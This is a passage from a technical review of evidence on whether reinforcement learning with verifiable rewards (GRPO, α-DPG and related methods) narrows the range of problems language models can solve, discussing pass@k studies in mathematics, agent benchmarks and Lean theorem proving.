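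One ablation added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. Pass@1 stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower than without the penalty. The theory doesn't predict this drop, because with $\beta$ this small, the exact optimum is practically the filtered model on any problem that the base model ever solves in testing. In the hospital billing experiment, a KL penalty instead raised pass@8 by nearly six points. The ablation is evidence that a small penalty doesn't reliably protect coverage, but it tested only one coefficient, so we can infer little about larger penalties.

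Raising the group size from 8 to 32 improved pass@128 slightly, but the base model still scored higher. Larger groups should help, because a solution with a 1% success rate appears in about 28% of groups of 32 but only 8% of groups of 8. However, the run with groups of 32 stopped after 220 steps because of its cost. Since coverage fell during training, stopping early could have produced the same improvement.

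### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A mathematics verifier usually checks only the final answer, so a model can pass by luck. This matters most when $k$ is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right one in 1,024 attempts.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that such luck explains why base models catch up. They define CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written chain of thought are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-32B, using an 8-billion-parameter model to judge each chain of thought several times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model and sometimes passed it. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025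 up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was smaller on MATH500 and AMC23, another competition set, because the base model soon found sound solutions too. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and checked some of the reasoning by hand. On GSM8K, they read every correct answer to the hardest problems each model solved, those with success rates above zero but below 5%. Each model solved 25 such problems, and the base model produced at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of them, compared with 23 for the trained model. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the 7B base model could occasionally answer without reasoning, which left 18. Among the hardest of these, the base model solved seven, with reasoning that was sound on five, flawed on one and ambiguous on one. The trained model solved six, four of them with sound reasoning.

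These checks show that the base model's rare successes are often genuine. They don't refute Wen and colleagues, whose result concerns a larger model on AIME, where the hand check compares only five problems with four. The programming results are better evidence against their argument, because the curves crossed there too and passing a full set of unit tests by luck is much harder than guessing a number.

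The judge is the weak point in Wen and colleagues' experiment. They checked some of its verdicts by hand and reported results under strict, lenient and majority rules, but they acknowledge that the judge makes mistakes and that they tested few models. It could also favour the fuller, tidier explanations that a trained model tends to write.

Luck can make the pass@k curves cross even if training destroys no real ability. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026), GRPO reduced the average number of distinct answers in 256 samples per problem from 18.2 to about four. A model that tries fewer distinct answers has fewer chances to hit the right one by luck. Exact conditioning on success would still keep the lucky passes, because an answer-only verifier doesn't distinguish them from other correct answers.

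Wen and colleagues also provide an unexpected test of conditioning. Suppose 20% of a model's outputs to a problem use sound reasoning and are right 90% of the time, while the other 80% use flawed reasoning and are right 10% of the time. The total probability of passing is 0.26, and sound reasoning accounts for 0.18 of that, or 69%. Conditioning on passing therefore raises the share of sound reasoning among all outputs from 20% to 69%. Among passing outputs, the share stays at 69%, because the verifier rewards them equally whether their reasoning is sound or flawed.

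When Wen and colleagues reproduced DAPO's training, the share of passing outputs judged to have sound reasoning rose steadily on the training problems. If those judgments are right, training changed the odds among passing outputs. Their theorem doesn't cover this change. It shows that GRPO makes sound reasoning more common overall whenever sound reasoning is more likely to reach the right answer, and conditioning does that too. One possible explanation for the change among passing outputs is that a sound method helps on many problems, while a lucky mistake usually helps on only one. After 180 steps, many of the passing outputs on easier training problems still contained flawed reasoning.

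### Sampling temperature and length of training

Training also lowers a model's entropy, so comparing both models at the same temperature may be unfair to the trained one. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's at temperature 0.6. On AMC23 this took a temperature of 0.9. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so the loss of entropy explains only part of the gap. Matching entropy isn't an ideal comparison either, because a model that has stopped producing failures should have lower entropy, and raising the temperature brings some of those failures back.

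Another objection is that the training runs were too short for the model to discover anything. Yue and colleagues can point to their Omni-MATH run, where more training made coverage worse. But that run's 450 steps of 128 problems each amount to about 29 passes over the same 2,000 problems, so it shows the effect of heavy repetition and provides little evidence about long training on fresh, varied problems. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more scale would help, and some later papers report gains in coverage with longer training or ordered curricula.

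### Later measurements

Yang asks how many of the published crossings could be due to chance. Estimates of pass@k at neighbouring values of $k$ reuse the same samples, so separate error bars at each $k$ can't establish that two curves cross. He computes a band that should contain the difference between the two curves at every $k$ with 95% confidence. He accepts a crossing only if the band lies entirely above zero at some $k$ and entirely below zero at a larger one.

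He applied this test to the four SimpleRL-Zoo models from Yue and colleagues' study, using a different set of 1,000 problems. All four fell behind their base models between $k=25$ and $k=74$, but only the 7B model passed the test, and narrowly. This weakens the claim that crossings are universal, but it is not good evidence that the other models lost nothing. The 14B and 32B models were about two points behind at $k=128$, and a test with 1,000 problems can easily miss a loss of that size.

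Yang also found that the limit on output length can determine whether the pass@k curves cross. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the curves for DeepScaleR-1.5B and its base model didn't cross, and the base model reached the limit in 31% of its outputs, compared with 12% for DeepScaleR. The curves did cross on the same problems when the limit was 32,000 tokens. He therefore used the longer limit for his main comparison, on 1,060 competition problems that do not appear in DeepScaleR's training set.

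| Trained model | Lead over base at $k=1$ | Lead at $k=128$ | Crossing passes the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | no |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | no |

For each of the two smaller models, there were 33 problems that the base model solved at least once and the trained model never did, and only about a dozen that the trained model solved and the base model never did. On the 33 lost problems, the trained models nearly always finished with a properly formatted answer, and more than half the time they gave the same wrong answer. Yang stresses that removing the lost problems makes the crossing disappear, but at $k=128$ this is true by definition, since only the newly solved problems can then separate the two models' scores. Yang's better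 evidence comes from an earlier evaluation of ProRL, in which 13 of 22 lost problems still had no passes after 4,352 attempts each. If the success rate on such a problem were even 0.1%, the chance of that many straight failures would be about 1%.

Yang's data also conflict with another prediction of exact conditioning. At the optimum, a problem's new success rate depends only on $\beta$ and its old success rate, so two problems with equal success rates before training should have equal rates afterward. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. Yang found reliable differences of this kind in all 20 of his comparisons. Many of those problems were outside the training data, where the prediction doesn't apply, so part of the spread may come from how training on some problems affects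 others.

In a controlled experiment, Yang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO four times, varying the group size and using KL coefficients of 0.001 or 0.0001. He tested the models on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts on the hard ones. All four fell behind the base model at around $k=200$ and were 10 to 17 problems behind at $k=4096$. Only one of the four crossings passed his test, and none of the deficits at $k=4096$ was clearly distinguishable from zero. A fifth model, fine-tuned on 1,405 worked solutions, finished clearly ahead of the base model, by 24 problems. These results agree with Yue and colleagues that training on outside solutions has an advantage and that a tiny KL penalty does not protect coverage. The GRPO models' loss was small, at most about 0.6% of the problems.

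Zhou also reports training runs, in which pass@256 fell from 69.1% to an average of 68.3% over three seeds. These runs can't count as an independent replication, because the scores for the base model and the first GRPO run match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal at pass@1 and pass@256 on both benchmarks. Yet Zhou describes a run of 1,000 steps with 256 problems each, and Yue and colleagues trained for 150 steps with 128 problems each.

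Two other papers found both gains and losses. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), ordinary RLVR raised pass@256 on some combinations of model and benchmark and lowered it on others, ending slightly below the base model on average. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some that the base model had failed in 256 attempts became solvable, but losses on other problems increasingly cancelled these gains. Restricting updates to problems with no passes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's, whereas updating only on problems with more passes could lower it. That fits the Omni-MATH run, where coverage kept falling as training repeated the same problems.

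In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) report an increase in coverage. They tested 13 checkpoints from the RLVR training of OLMo-2-1B, an open model from Ai2, on GSM8K. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They conclude that the model became more precise without losing breadth.

The rise in pass@256 is much weaker evidence than it appears from the percentages. Bangera and Gupta measured it on 128 problems, and the number solved rose from 121 to 124. Even if the model gained three problems and lost none, three changes would all go the same way by chance a quarter of the time. Their first checkpoint was 200 steps into training, so they can't compare the final model with the one RLVR started from, and they would miss any earlier losses. Only seven problems were unsolved at that checkpoint, which left little room for a gain.

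Bangera and Gupta also planted arithmetic mistakes in the model's worked solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from its internal activations. The classifiers did about equally well at every checkpoint, although a similar classifier could tell early checkpoints from late ones by their activations at the final answer. They take this as a sign that RLVR changed what the model outputs more than how it represents errors, but limit the claim to one small model and one kind of arithmetic. A model could also learn a new way to solve a problem without changing how it represents arithmetic mistakes, so the result is at most indirect evidence for sharpening.

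## Base and post-trained models compared on agent tasks

Agent tasks look more promising than mathematics and code for finding new abilities, because a base model has already read many worked solutions in mathematics and code. In an agent task, the model repeatedly calls a tool, such as a search function, reads the result and decides what to do next. Pretraining data contains much less text of this kind. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that base models can solve many such tasks without the further training one might expect them to need, and that the larger ones often solve more of them than their trained versions when both get enough attempts.

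### Fourteen pairs and three benchmarks

Oh and colleagues compared 14 pairs of openly released models with 3 to 35 billion parameters, from the Gemma-4, Ministral-3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families. Each pair consists of a base model and the post-trained model that the same developer released. Post-training is everything after pretraining, and can include fine-tuning on example answers and training on human preferences as well as RLVR. Each model made 128 attempts at every task in three benchmarks:

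- BFCL's multi-turn section has 800 tasks in four categories, and Oh and colleagues used only the 200 in the basic category. Each task requires a series of function calls. A checker compares the final state of the simulated system with the correct one.
- WebShop has 500 shopping instructions for a simulated online shop. An attempt passes only if the purchase matches the instruction completely.
- ACEBench contributes 770 tool-use tasks, but only 20 of them are multi-turn agent tasks.

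A base model has no chat format and continues whatever text it gets. Oh and colleagues therefore gave it a light harness, a program that describes the tools as Python functions, specifies a fixed format for calling them and passes the calls to the benchmark. The harness also stops the model when it starts writing a tool's reply itself. The prompt contains no solved examples. The post-trained models used each benchmark's default set-up.

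### Tasks that training lost

The largest loss was on WebShop, where the base version of gemma-4-31B solved 87.6% of the tasks at least once and the post-trained version solved 56.0%. The table groups the tasks by how many of the 128 attempts passed, and includes the results that exact conditioning of the base model would give.

| gemma-4-31B on WebShop | All attempts pass | Some pass | None pass |
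|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0% | 87.6% | 12.4% |
| Post-trained model | 26.0% | 30.0% | 44.0% |
| Base model conditioned on success | at least 87.6% | 0% | at most 12.4% |

If post-training conditions the model on success, tasks in the middle column should move to the left. Many did, but more moved to the right. The base model solved 165 tasks that the post-trained model did not, and the post-trained model solved seven that the base model did not.

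For most of these 165 tasks, the base model's success was not a fluke that turned up once in 128 attempts. Figures in the paper's appendix imply that it failed about 13 times on average before its first pass, a success rate of roughly 6%. A model that kept that rate would fail all 128 attempts on fewer than one task in 2,000. Some of the base model's passes may still be lucky. Oh and colleagues say that their benchmarks rule out credit for flawed attempts, but WebShop scores only the purchase, so a model that chooses carelessly among plausible products will sometimes buy the right one.

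### Model size and benchmark

On WebShop, the smallest Gemma-4 base model needs more than 128 attempts to overtake its post-trained version, while the 31B base model needs about three. When results are averaged over all three benchmarks and the largest model in each family, the base models overtake the post-trained ones at about 22 attempts. In the same average for the smallest models, the base models don't overtake the post-trained ones within 128 attempts.

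Oh and colleagues' explanation is that small base models lack basic skills that post-training supplies, such as writing a valid tool call. The smallest Gemma-4 base model passes only 1.4% of single attempts on BFCL, and post-training raises its coverage from 27.0% to 38.5%. A large base model can already do these things sometimes, so it gains less from post-training and can lose more. Size isn't the only factor, though, since on WebShop the 8B Ministral model lost 24 points of coverage and the 14B model lost six.

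The benchmark matters at least as much. Oh and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for each change in coverage. In the table, a change is clear if its interval excludes zero.

| Benchmark | Coverage clearly fell | Coverage clearly rose | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| WebShop | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| ACEBench | 8 | 1 | 5 |

So on BFCL, which requires strictly formatted calls over many turns, post-training usually did what one would have expected and made more tasks solvable.

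### The sharpening tax

To summarise each comparison in one number, Oh and colleagues measure how much a model gains from retrying. For a budget of $K$ attempts, their measure is equivalent to

$$S(K) = \frac{\text{pass@}K - M}{1-\text{pass@}1},$$

where $M$ is the average of pass@1, pass@2 and so on up to pass@$(K-1)$. The numerator is the average gain from raising a smaller number of attempts to $K$, and the denominator is the failure rate on the first attempt. The calibrated sharpening tax is the base model's $S(K)$ minus the post-trained model's.

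If a base model solves three problems with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and $K=3$, its pass@1, pass@2 and pass@3 are 0.2000, 0.3133 and 0.3820. This gives $M = 0.2567$ and $S(3) = (0.3820 - 0.2567)/0.8 = 0.157$.

| Model | Success rates | pass@1 | pass@3 | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5, 0.1, 0 | 0.200 | 0.382 | – |
| Conditioned exactly | 1, 1, 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.157 |
| Narrowed | 1, 0, 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.157 |

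Neither trained model gains anything from a retry, so both have $S(3)=0$ and the same tax. Only the narrowed model has lost the ability to solve a problem. Exact conditioning can therefore produce the maximum tax without reducing coverage.

At 128 attempts, the tax was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark, but coverage rose in 12 of those 36. On BFCL, gemma-4-12B had a tax of 0.075 even though post-training raised its coverage from 47% to 74%. On WebShop, gemma-4-31B had a tax of only 0.036, although its coverage fell by almost 32 points. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that a positive tax can mean either lost coverage or quicker success, and they separate the two in an appendix. But they also present the 36 positive cases as evidence that the trade-off with coverage is general, a claim that can be tested only with the coverage figures. The tax is better suited to predicting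 how much retrying will help. Estimates from eight attempts on half of the tasks ranked the combinations much as 32 attempts on the other half did (a rank correlation of 0.85).

### Harness, thinking mode and training recipe

Oh and colleagues tested eight of the pairs with and without the harness, at 32 attempts per task. Six of the eight base models solved nothing on BFCL without it. The harness usually made the post-trained models do worse, lowering their average BFCL coverage from 61.9% to 37.1%. It is therefore reasonable to give each type of model its own set-up. The different set-ups don't fully explain the largest loss, because the base version of gemma-4-31B still led the post-trained version on WebShop, by 78.4% to 54.4%, when both used the harness.

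However, whether a task counts as solvable depends on the harness. Without it, the base gemma-4-31B solved 38.8% of the WebShop tasks in 32 attempts, fewer than its post-trained version did.

Oh and colleagues also switched off the post-trained models' thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before it acts. They did this because they compared models by number of attempts rather than tokens, and thinking would have given the post-trained models more computation per attempt. But RLVR usually rewards outputs with long reasoning, so they may have switched off the behaviour it had changed most. With thinking on, coverage improved for the two post-trained models they checked, but the base models still caught up at large $k$. Both checks were on BFCL, where post-training had done little harm to coverage, so they provide little evidence about the much larger losses on WebShop.

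Sampling temperature is another possible explanation. Oh and colleagues raised it to as much as 1.3 for the largest post-trained model in each family. This usually improved coverage at large budgets but never improved pass@1. Results barely changed for the post-trained gemma-4-31B, so a slightly flatter distribution isn't enough to recover the tasks it lost.

These results show that the released models aren't simply base models conditioned on success, at least on tasks like WebShop's. They don't show that RLVR failed to reach its optimum. The developers haven't disclosed their training data, so the benchmark tasks may not have been among the training problems. And if fine-tuning came before RLVR, the reference model for RLVR was the fine-tuned model, which might already have lost the ability to solve the tasks that only the base models solved.

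### Reinforcement learning on its own

Two controlled experiments help separate the effects of the training stages. Oh and colleagues further trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is already post-trained, on two small games. Sokoban requires pushing a box onto a target, and FrozenLake requires crossing slippery ice without falling into a hole. They used GRPO and PPO, an older algorithm that estimates its baseline with a second network, and no KL penalty. On 64 new tasks per game, pass@128 fell from 76.6% to about 55% on Sokoban with either algorithm, and from 89.1% to 74.1% (PPO) or 77.8% (GRPO) on FrozenLake. Reinforcement learning alone can therefore reduce the range of unseen tasks a model can solve, possibly because updates on some tasks interfere with others.

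In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same 200 questions. They trained one with GRPO, using a pass-or-fail reward and a KL penalty, and fine-tuned the other on expert solutions. The test included 100 questions in which the second search depends on the result of the first, such as one asking for the nationality of a film's director. Given 64 attempts at each question, the GRPO model solved five that the starting model had failed and failed one that it had solved. The fine-tuned model solved three that the starting model had failed and failed seven that it had solved.

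Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends what an agent can do, but six changed questions are too few to support that. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as five to one 22% of the time. Their direct comparison of the two trained models is stronger evidence of a difference. The GRPO model solved nine questions that the fine-tuned model missed, and missed one that the fine-tuned model solved. In this case, imitating expert solutions left coverage lower than reinforcement learning did.

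Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, report that reinforcement learning raised pass@k at every $k$ they tested on four benchmarks, including FrozenLake. The number of turns may explain the conflict with the result from Oh and colleagues, who allowed at most five turns, with up to two moves in each. Zhu and colleagues found that their trained models' advantage shrank, and on some tasks reversed, when an agent had only a few turns. Much of the improvement from training was in recovering from mistakes, which takes extra turns. On FrozenLake, their trained model finished 51.3% of games after a deliberately inserted error, compared with 38.6% for the starting model.

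Zhu and colleagues' data also allow a rough test of conditioning. If a tool always gives the same reply to the same call, exact conditioning should raise the log-probability of every successful attempt at a task by $\log(1/s)$, where $s$ is the starting model's success rate on that task. For a task it solves once in 128 attempts, the rise is 4.9. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the average rise was about 26 for the starting model's own successes and 228 for the trained model's. These averages may cover different tasks, but the gap suggests that training greatly changed the relative probabilities of successful attempts. This needn't mean that the trained model uses new strategies, because small changes in the wording of its reasoning could add up to 228 over thousands of tokens.

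### A temperature for each prompt

Oh and colleagues propose to reduce the loss of coverage with posterior-tempered group sampling (PTGS), which changes only how the training algorithm draws its samples. It keeps a running count of passes and failures for each prompt, giving recent attempts more weight, and uses the count to form a probability distribution over the current success rate. Before each new group, it draws a rate $\hat p$ from that distribution and sets the temperature to

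$$T = \tau^{h(\hat p)},$$

where $h$ falls from 1 at $\hat p = 0$ to 0 at a chosen target rate and $-1$ at $\hat p = 1$. With $\tau = 1.5$ and a target of 0.5, a prompt with an estimated rate of 0.1 gets a temperature of 1.38, and one with a rate of 0.9 gets 0.72.

A higher temperature is meant to produce more passes on hard prompts before the model stops producing them. If it raises a success rate from 1% to 3%, the share of groups of 16 attempts with at least one pass rises from 15% to 39%. A higher temperature can also make a model worse at a hard task, but groups without a pass did become rarer in the experiments.

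| Training method | Sokoban pass@1 | Sokoban pass@128 | FrozenLake pass@1 | FrozenLake pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.7% | 76.6% | 26.3% | 89.1% |
| PPO | 46.5% | 55.0% | 63.7% | 74.1% |
| PPO with PTGS | 61.1% | 69.7% | 65.0% | 80.0% |
| GRPO | 36.5% | 55.3% | 63.4% | 77.8% |
| GRPO with PTGS | 39.1% | 72.5% | 67.3% | 81.2% |

Each trained result is an average of five runs. PTGS improved both measures in every comparison, although none of the PTGS models recovered all of the starting model's coverage. The starting model solved one Sokoban task in 4 of 128 attempts. Four of the five models trained with PPO never solved that task, while all five trained with PTGS solved it at least once.

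The size of the gains is uncertain. With PPO on FrozenLake, the 95% intervals for pass@128 overlap heavily (74.1 ± 7.2 and 80.0 ± 8.3). Oh and colleagues chose $\tau = 1.5$ for PPO from four values because it gave the best accuracy and coverage. They report results on the same measures, so the choice probably inflates the reported gains. On Sokoban, training on every prompt at a temperature of 1.5 achieved much of the improvement, with a pass@1 of 57.4% and a pass@128 of 64.4%. On FrozenLake, the same fixed temperature reduced pass@128 to 68.4%, below ordinary PPO, so the benefit on that task seems to depend on treating hard and easy prompts differently.

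## Training toward the filtered model on Lean proofs

The filtered model has an explicit formula, so an algorithm can train a model toward it directly instead of approaching it by shrinking a penalty. Kruszewski and colleagues tried this with a model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. A lucky guess is very unlikely to pass Lean's checker, though it can match the answer to a competition problem.

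### Between forward and reverse KL

To aim at a distribution, an algorithm needs a measure of distance from it. Because reverse KL to the filtered model is infinite for an ordinary language model, Kruszewski and colleagues use the α-divergence, which has one adjustable number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$D_\alpha(\pi,\pi_*) = \frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\Big[1-\sum_y \pi(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_*(y)^{1-\alpha}\Big].$$

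This divergence approaches the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_*\,\|\,\pi)$, as $\alpha$ approaches 0, and the reverse KL as $\alpha$ approaches 1. For $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1, it is finite even if the model sometimes fails.

They also prove that the divergence splits into two parts. If the model passes with probability $\mu$, and $\pi^+$ is its distribution given that it passes,

$$D_\alpha(\pi,\pi_*) = \frac{1-\mu^\alpha}{\alpha(1-\alpha)} + \mu^\alpha D_\alpha(\pi^+,\pi_*).$$

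The first part penalises failing, and the second penalises having the wrong mix of passing outputs. Near $\alpha=1$, the penalty for failing grows without limit while the penalty for the wrong mix stays finite, so minimising the divergence is almost the same as maximising the success rate. Near $\alpha=0$, the penalty for failing is only $-\log\mu$, and the mix matters much more.

The table applies this to the two imperfect five-output models that Dymetman compared: the filtered model with some probability moved to failures, and a more accurate model that nearly always gives output 3.

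| $\alpha$ | Right mix, 93% success | Lopsided mix, 98% success |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 0.99 | 7.0 | 2.6 |

The lopsided model becomes the closer of the two at an $\alpha$ of about 0.92. The same switch happens under the penalised reward when $\beta$ is small.

### The update rule

The algorithm, α-DPG (DPG stands for distributional policy gradient), samples outputs from the current model as GRPO does, but replaces the reward with

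$$R(y) = \left(\frac{\pi_*(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1.$$

It caps this score at 10, subtracts the average score of the other outputs to the same prompt, and then takes an ordinary policy-gradient step.

| Output | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, at a quarter of its target probability | 3 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Passes, at its target probability | 0 | 0 | 0 |
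| Passes, at twice its target probability | −0.5 | −0.29 | −0.001 |
| Fails | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At $\alpha=0.999$, all passing outputs score about 0 and all failures score −1. This is the usual pass-or-fail reward shifted down by one, and subtracting the average removes the shift, so the algorithm reduces to the plain policy gradient. At low $\alpha$, the algorithm reinforces passing outputs more strongly if training has made them too rare. It can also learn from a group in which every output passes, whereas GRPO gets no signal from such a group.

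For a passing output, $\pi_*(y)$ is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/s$, so the algorithm needs the success rate $s$ of the reference model on each problem. One way to get it is to draw 128 samples from the reference model before training and count the passes. In their main runs, Kruszewski and colleagues instead used the four outputs sampled for the problem at each training step. These come from the current model, so each pass has to be reweighted:

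$$\hat s = \frac14\sum_{i=1}^{4} v(y_i)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)}{\pi_\theta(y_i)}.$$

This estimate is correct on average but very crude. For a problem with a 1% success rate at the start of training, it is usually 0, and it is 0.25 when a single sample passes. Even so, the version with 128 samples had no clear advantage in the tests.

The four-sample estimate also affects how much weight each problem gets. If the algorithm computes $\hat s$ from the same four outputs that it then scores, as the paper's description suggests, the estimated ratios $\pi_*/\pi_\theta$ in any group with a pass add up to 4. At $\alpha=0$, a lone pass then scores 4 points more than the failures. If three outputs pass and training has changed their probabilities equally, each scores only 1.33 more. The plain policy gradient gives a difference of 1 in both cases. Low $\alpha$ therefore shifts effort toward hard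 problems as well as toward rare proofs, and either change could help preserve coverage. (The ratio could also never exceed 4, so the cap of 10 would matter only with success rates estimated in advance.)

### Rejection fine-tuning as the forward-KL limit

At $\alpha=0$, the average update for a problem is

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\left(\frac{\pi_*(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}-1\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y) = \sum_y \pi_*(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y).$$

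The −1 drops out because the model's probabilities always sum to one, so raising all their logarithms together is impossible. Writing $\pi_*$ in terms of the reference model turns the right-hand side into

$$\frac{1}{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[v(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

This is the update for rejection fine-tuning, which Kruszewski and colleagues credit to Zelikman and colleagues (2022) and Yuan and colleagues (2023).

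The factor $1/s$ matters only when one network trains on many problems. If we draw the same number of samples for every problem and keep all the passes, a problem with a 50% success rate contributes 50 times as many training examples as one with a 1% success rate. Keeping an equal number of passes per problem fixes this, but a hard problem then needs far more samples.

Rejection fine-tuning also usually trains on a fixed pool of outputs. If the pool has four passing proofs of a theorem, a type of proof with 20% of the passing probability will be missing 41% of the time. Kruszewski and colleagues point out that the network can overfit to such a pool, whereas α-DPG keeps drawing new samples from a model that passes more and more often. When the samples come from a frozen reference model, though, training can't make rare proofs disappear from them. The Lean experiment didn't include rejection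 fine-tuning, so the run at $\alpha=0$ is the nearest thing to a test of it.

### Results on 200 new theorems

The reference model was DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned to write Lean. Kruszewski and colleagues took 10,000 problems known to be solvable and held out 200 of them for testing. Each method trained for 200 steps with 512 outputs per step. For α-DPG and GRPO, these were four outputs for each of 128 problems, so a typical training problem came up two or three times in the run. The GRPO runs used the Dr. GRPO variant. The scores below come from 256 attempts at each test problem.

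| Method | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| Pass@k training | 55.9% | 87.5% |
| α-DPG, $\alpha=0$ | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α-DPG, $\alpha=0.25$ | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, $\alpha=0.9$ | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, $\alpha=0.999$ | 71.7% | 81.5% |

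GRPO without a penalty starts almost 15 points ahead of the reference model, but the reference model has overtaken it by $k=16$. Depending on $\alpha$, α-DPG ranges from slightly more coverage than the reference model to about the same result as GRPO.

I trust the loss of coverage under GRPO more than the gain at low $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.25$, the model solved seven problems that the reference model missed and missed three that the reference model solved. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Coverage also drops from 86.0% at $\alpha=0.96$ to 81.5% at 0.97 and rises to 83.5% at 0.98, which gives some idea of the noise. GPG, another policy-gradient method with the same coverage as GRPO, gained three problems and lost 14, which chance would produce only about 1% of the time.

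Kruszewski and colleagues also sorted the test problems by difficulty. The reference model solved 45 of them at least once but in fewer than 20% of its attempts. After GRPO, 21 of these 45 had no passes in 256 attempts. The claim that GRPO loses nearly half of the hard problems is based on this result, but that share is probably too high. The same breakdown implies that GRPO solved only 75.5% of all the test problems, not 81.0%, so it may describe a different run. GPG and RLOO, which both had a coverage of about 81%, lost 13 and 12 of the 45, so a loss of a little over a quarter seems more likely for GRPO.

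The researchers drew 16 proofs of one test problem from each of several models, and all 16 from the GRPO model were identical. To repeat a proof like this even half the time, the filtered model would need to put about 96% of its probability on that proof. The paper doesn't report the proof's share of the reference model's passing probability, and one problem isn't enough to show how common such repetition is. All the models' proofs of this problem, including those from α-DPG, were already likely under the reference model, as expected from sharpening.

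The model trained with GRPO also used a narrower range of lemmas. The entropy of the lemmas in its attempts was 2.60, compared with 4.14 for the reference model and 3.87 for α-DPG at $\alpha=0.25$. These figures include failed attempts, so exact conditioning on success might also have lowered the entropy.

### Whether the trade-off comes from the divergence

If the reference model were conditioned exactly on passing these test problems, its pass@1 would be at least 86.5% and it would lose no coverage. The target itself therefore involves no trade-off between accuracy and coverage. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the divergence used in training, because a network that can't match the filtered model must fall short in some way, and minimizing reverse KL makes it lose variety.

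Their results also fit a simpler explanation. The runs at low $\alpha$ may have kept more coverage partly because they had changed the model less. α-DPG went about a fifth of the way from 55.3% to 86.5% at $\alpha=0.25$ and about half the way at $\alpha=0.999$. Stopping GRPO when its pass@1 reaches 62% and measuring its coverage then would test this explanation, but the published work compares the runs only at their ends. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest raising $\alpha$ gradually during training. If a model trained that way kept more coverage than one trained at high $\alpha$ throughout, the path of training would be at least partly responsible.

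The evidence that low values of $\alpha$ work best is also limited to this one prover. In a preprint of the paper, Kruszewski and colleagues reported that intermediate values gave the best coverage, and they included a second experiment that the conference version left out. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the hardest MATH problems and tested it on Minerva. GRPO lost less than one point of coverage. Coverage was highest at $\alpha=0.9$, about three points above the base model, and lower values did no better. The researchers suspected that the cause was the four-sample estimate of the success rate, which matters most at low $\alpha$.

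### What a strong KL penalty preserved

A KL penalty of $\beta=0.1$ prevented almost all the losses seen when GRPO was trained without one. Only three of the 45 hard problems became unsolved, four previously unsolved problems gained at least one pass, and the entropy of the lemmas stayed at 3.94. However, pass@1 was nine points lower than with unpenalized GRPO.

This penalty is 100 times larger than the coefficient of 0.001 that failed to preserve coverage in the experiments of Yue and colleagues. It is still weak, because the exact optimum at this $\beta$ would almost always pass on all but the very hardest problems. The trained model scored 60.7% on new theorems from the same collection as the training problems, and a model near the optimum on the training problems would probably have scored much higher. The likeliest explanation is that the penalty preserved coverage by slowing the model's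 change during training, and that 200 steps left it far from the optimum. It is not known whether coverage would have survived a much longer run.

### What other remedies change

Other methods for preserving variety change different parts of the training procedure. Some keep the reference model's relative probabilities among passing outputs, while others deliberately make them more equal.

| Method | What it changes | Odds among passing outputs at the optimum |
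|---|---|---|
| DPH-RL | the divergence in the penalty | as in the reference model |
| Pass@k training | the reward, which depends on a group of attempts | as in the reference model, given a KL penalty |
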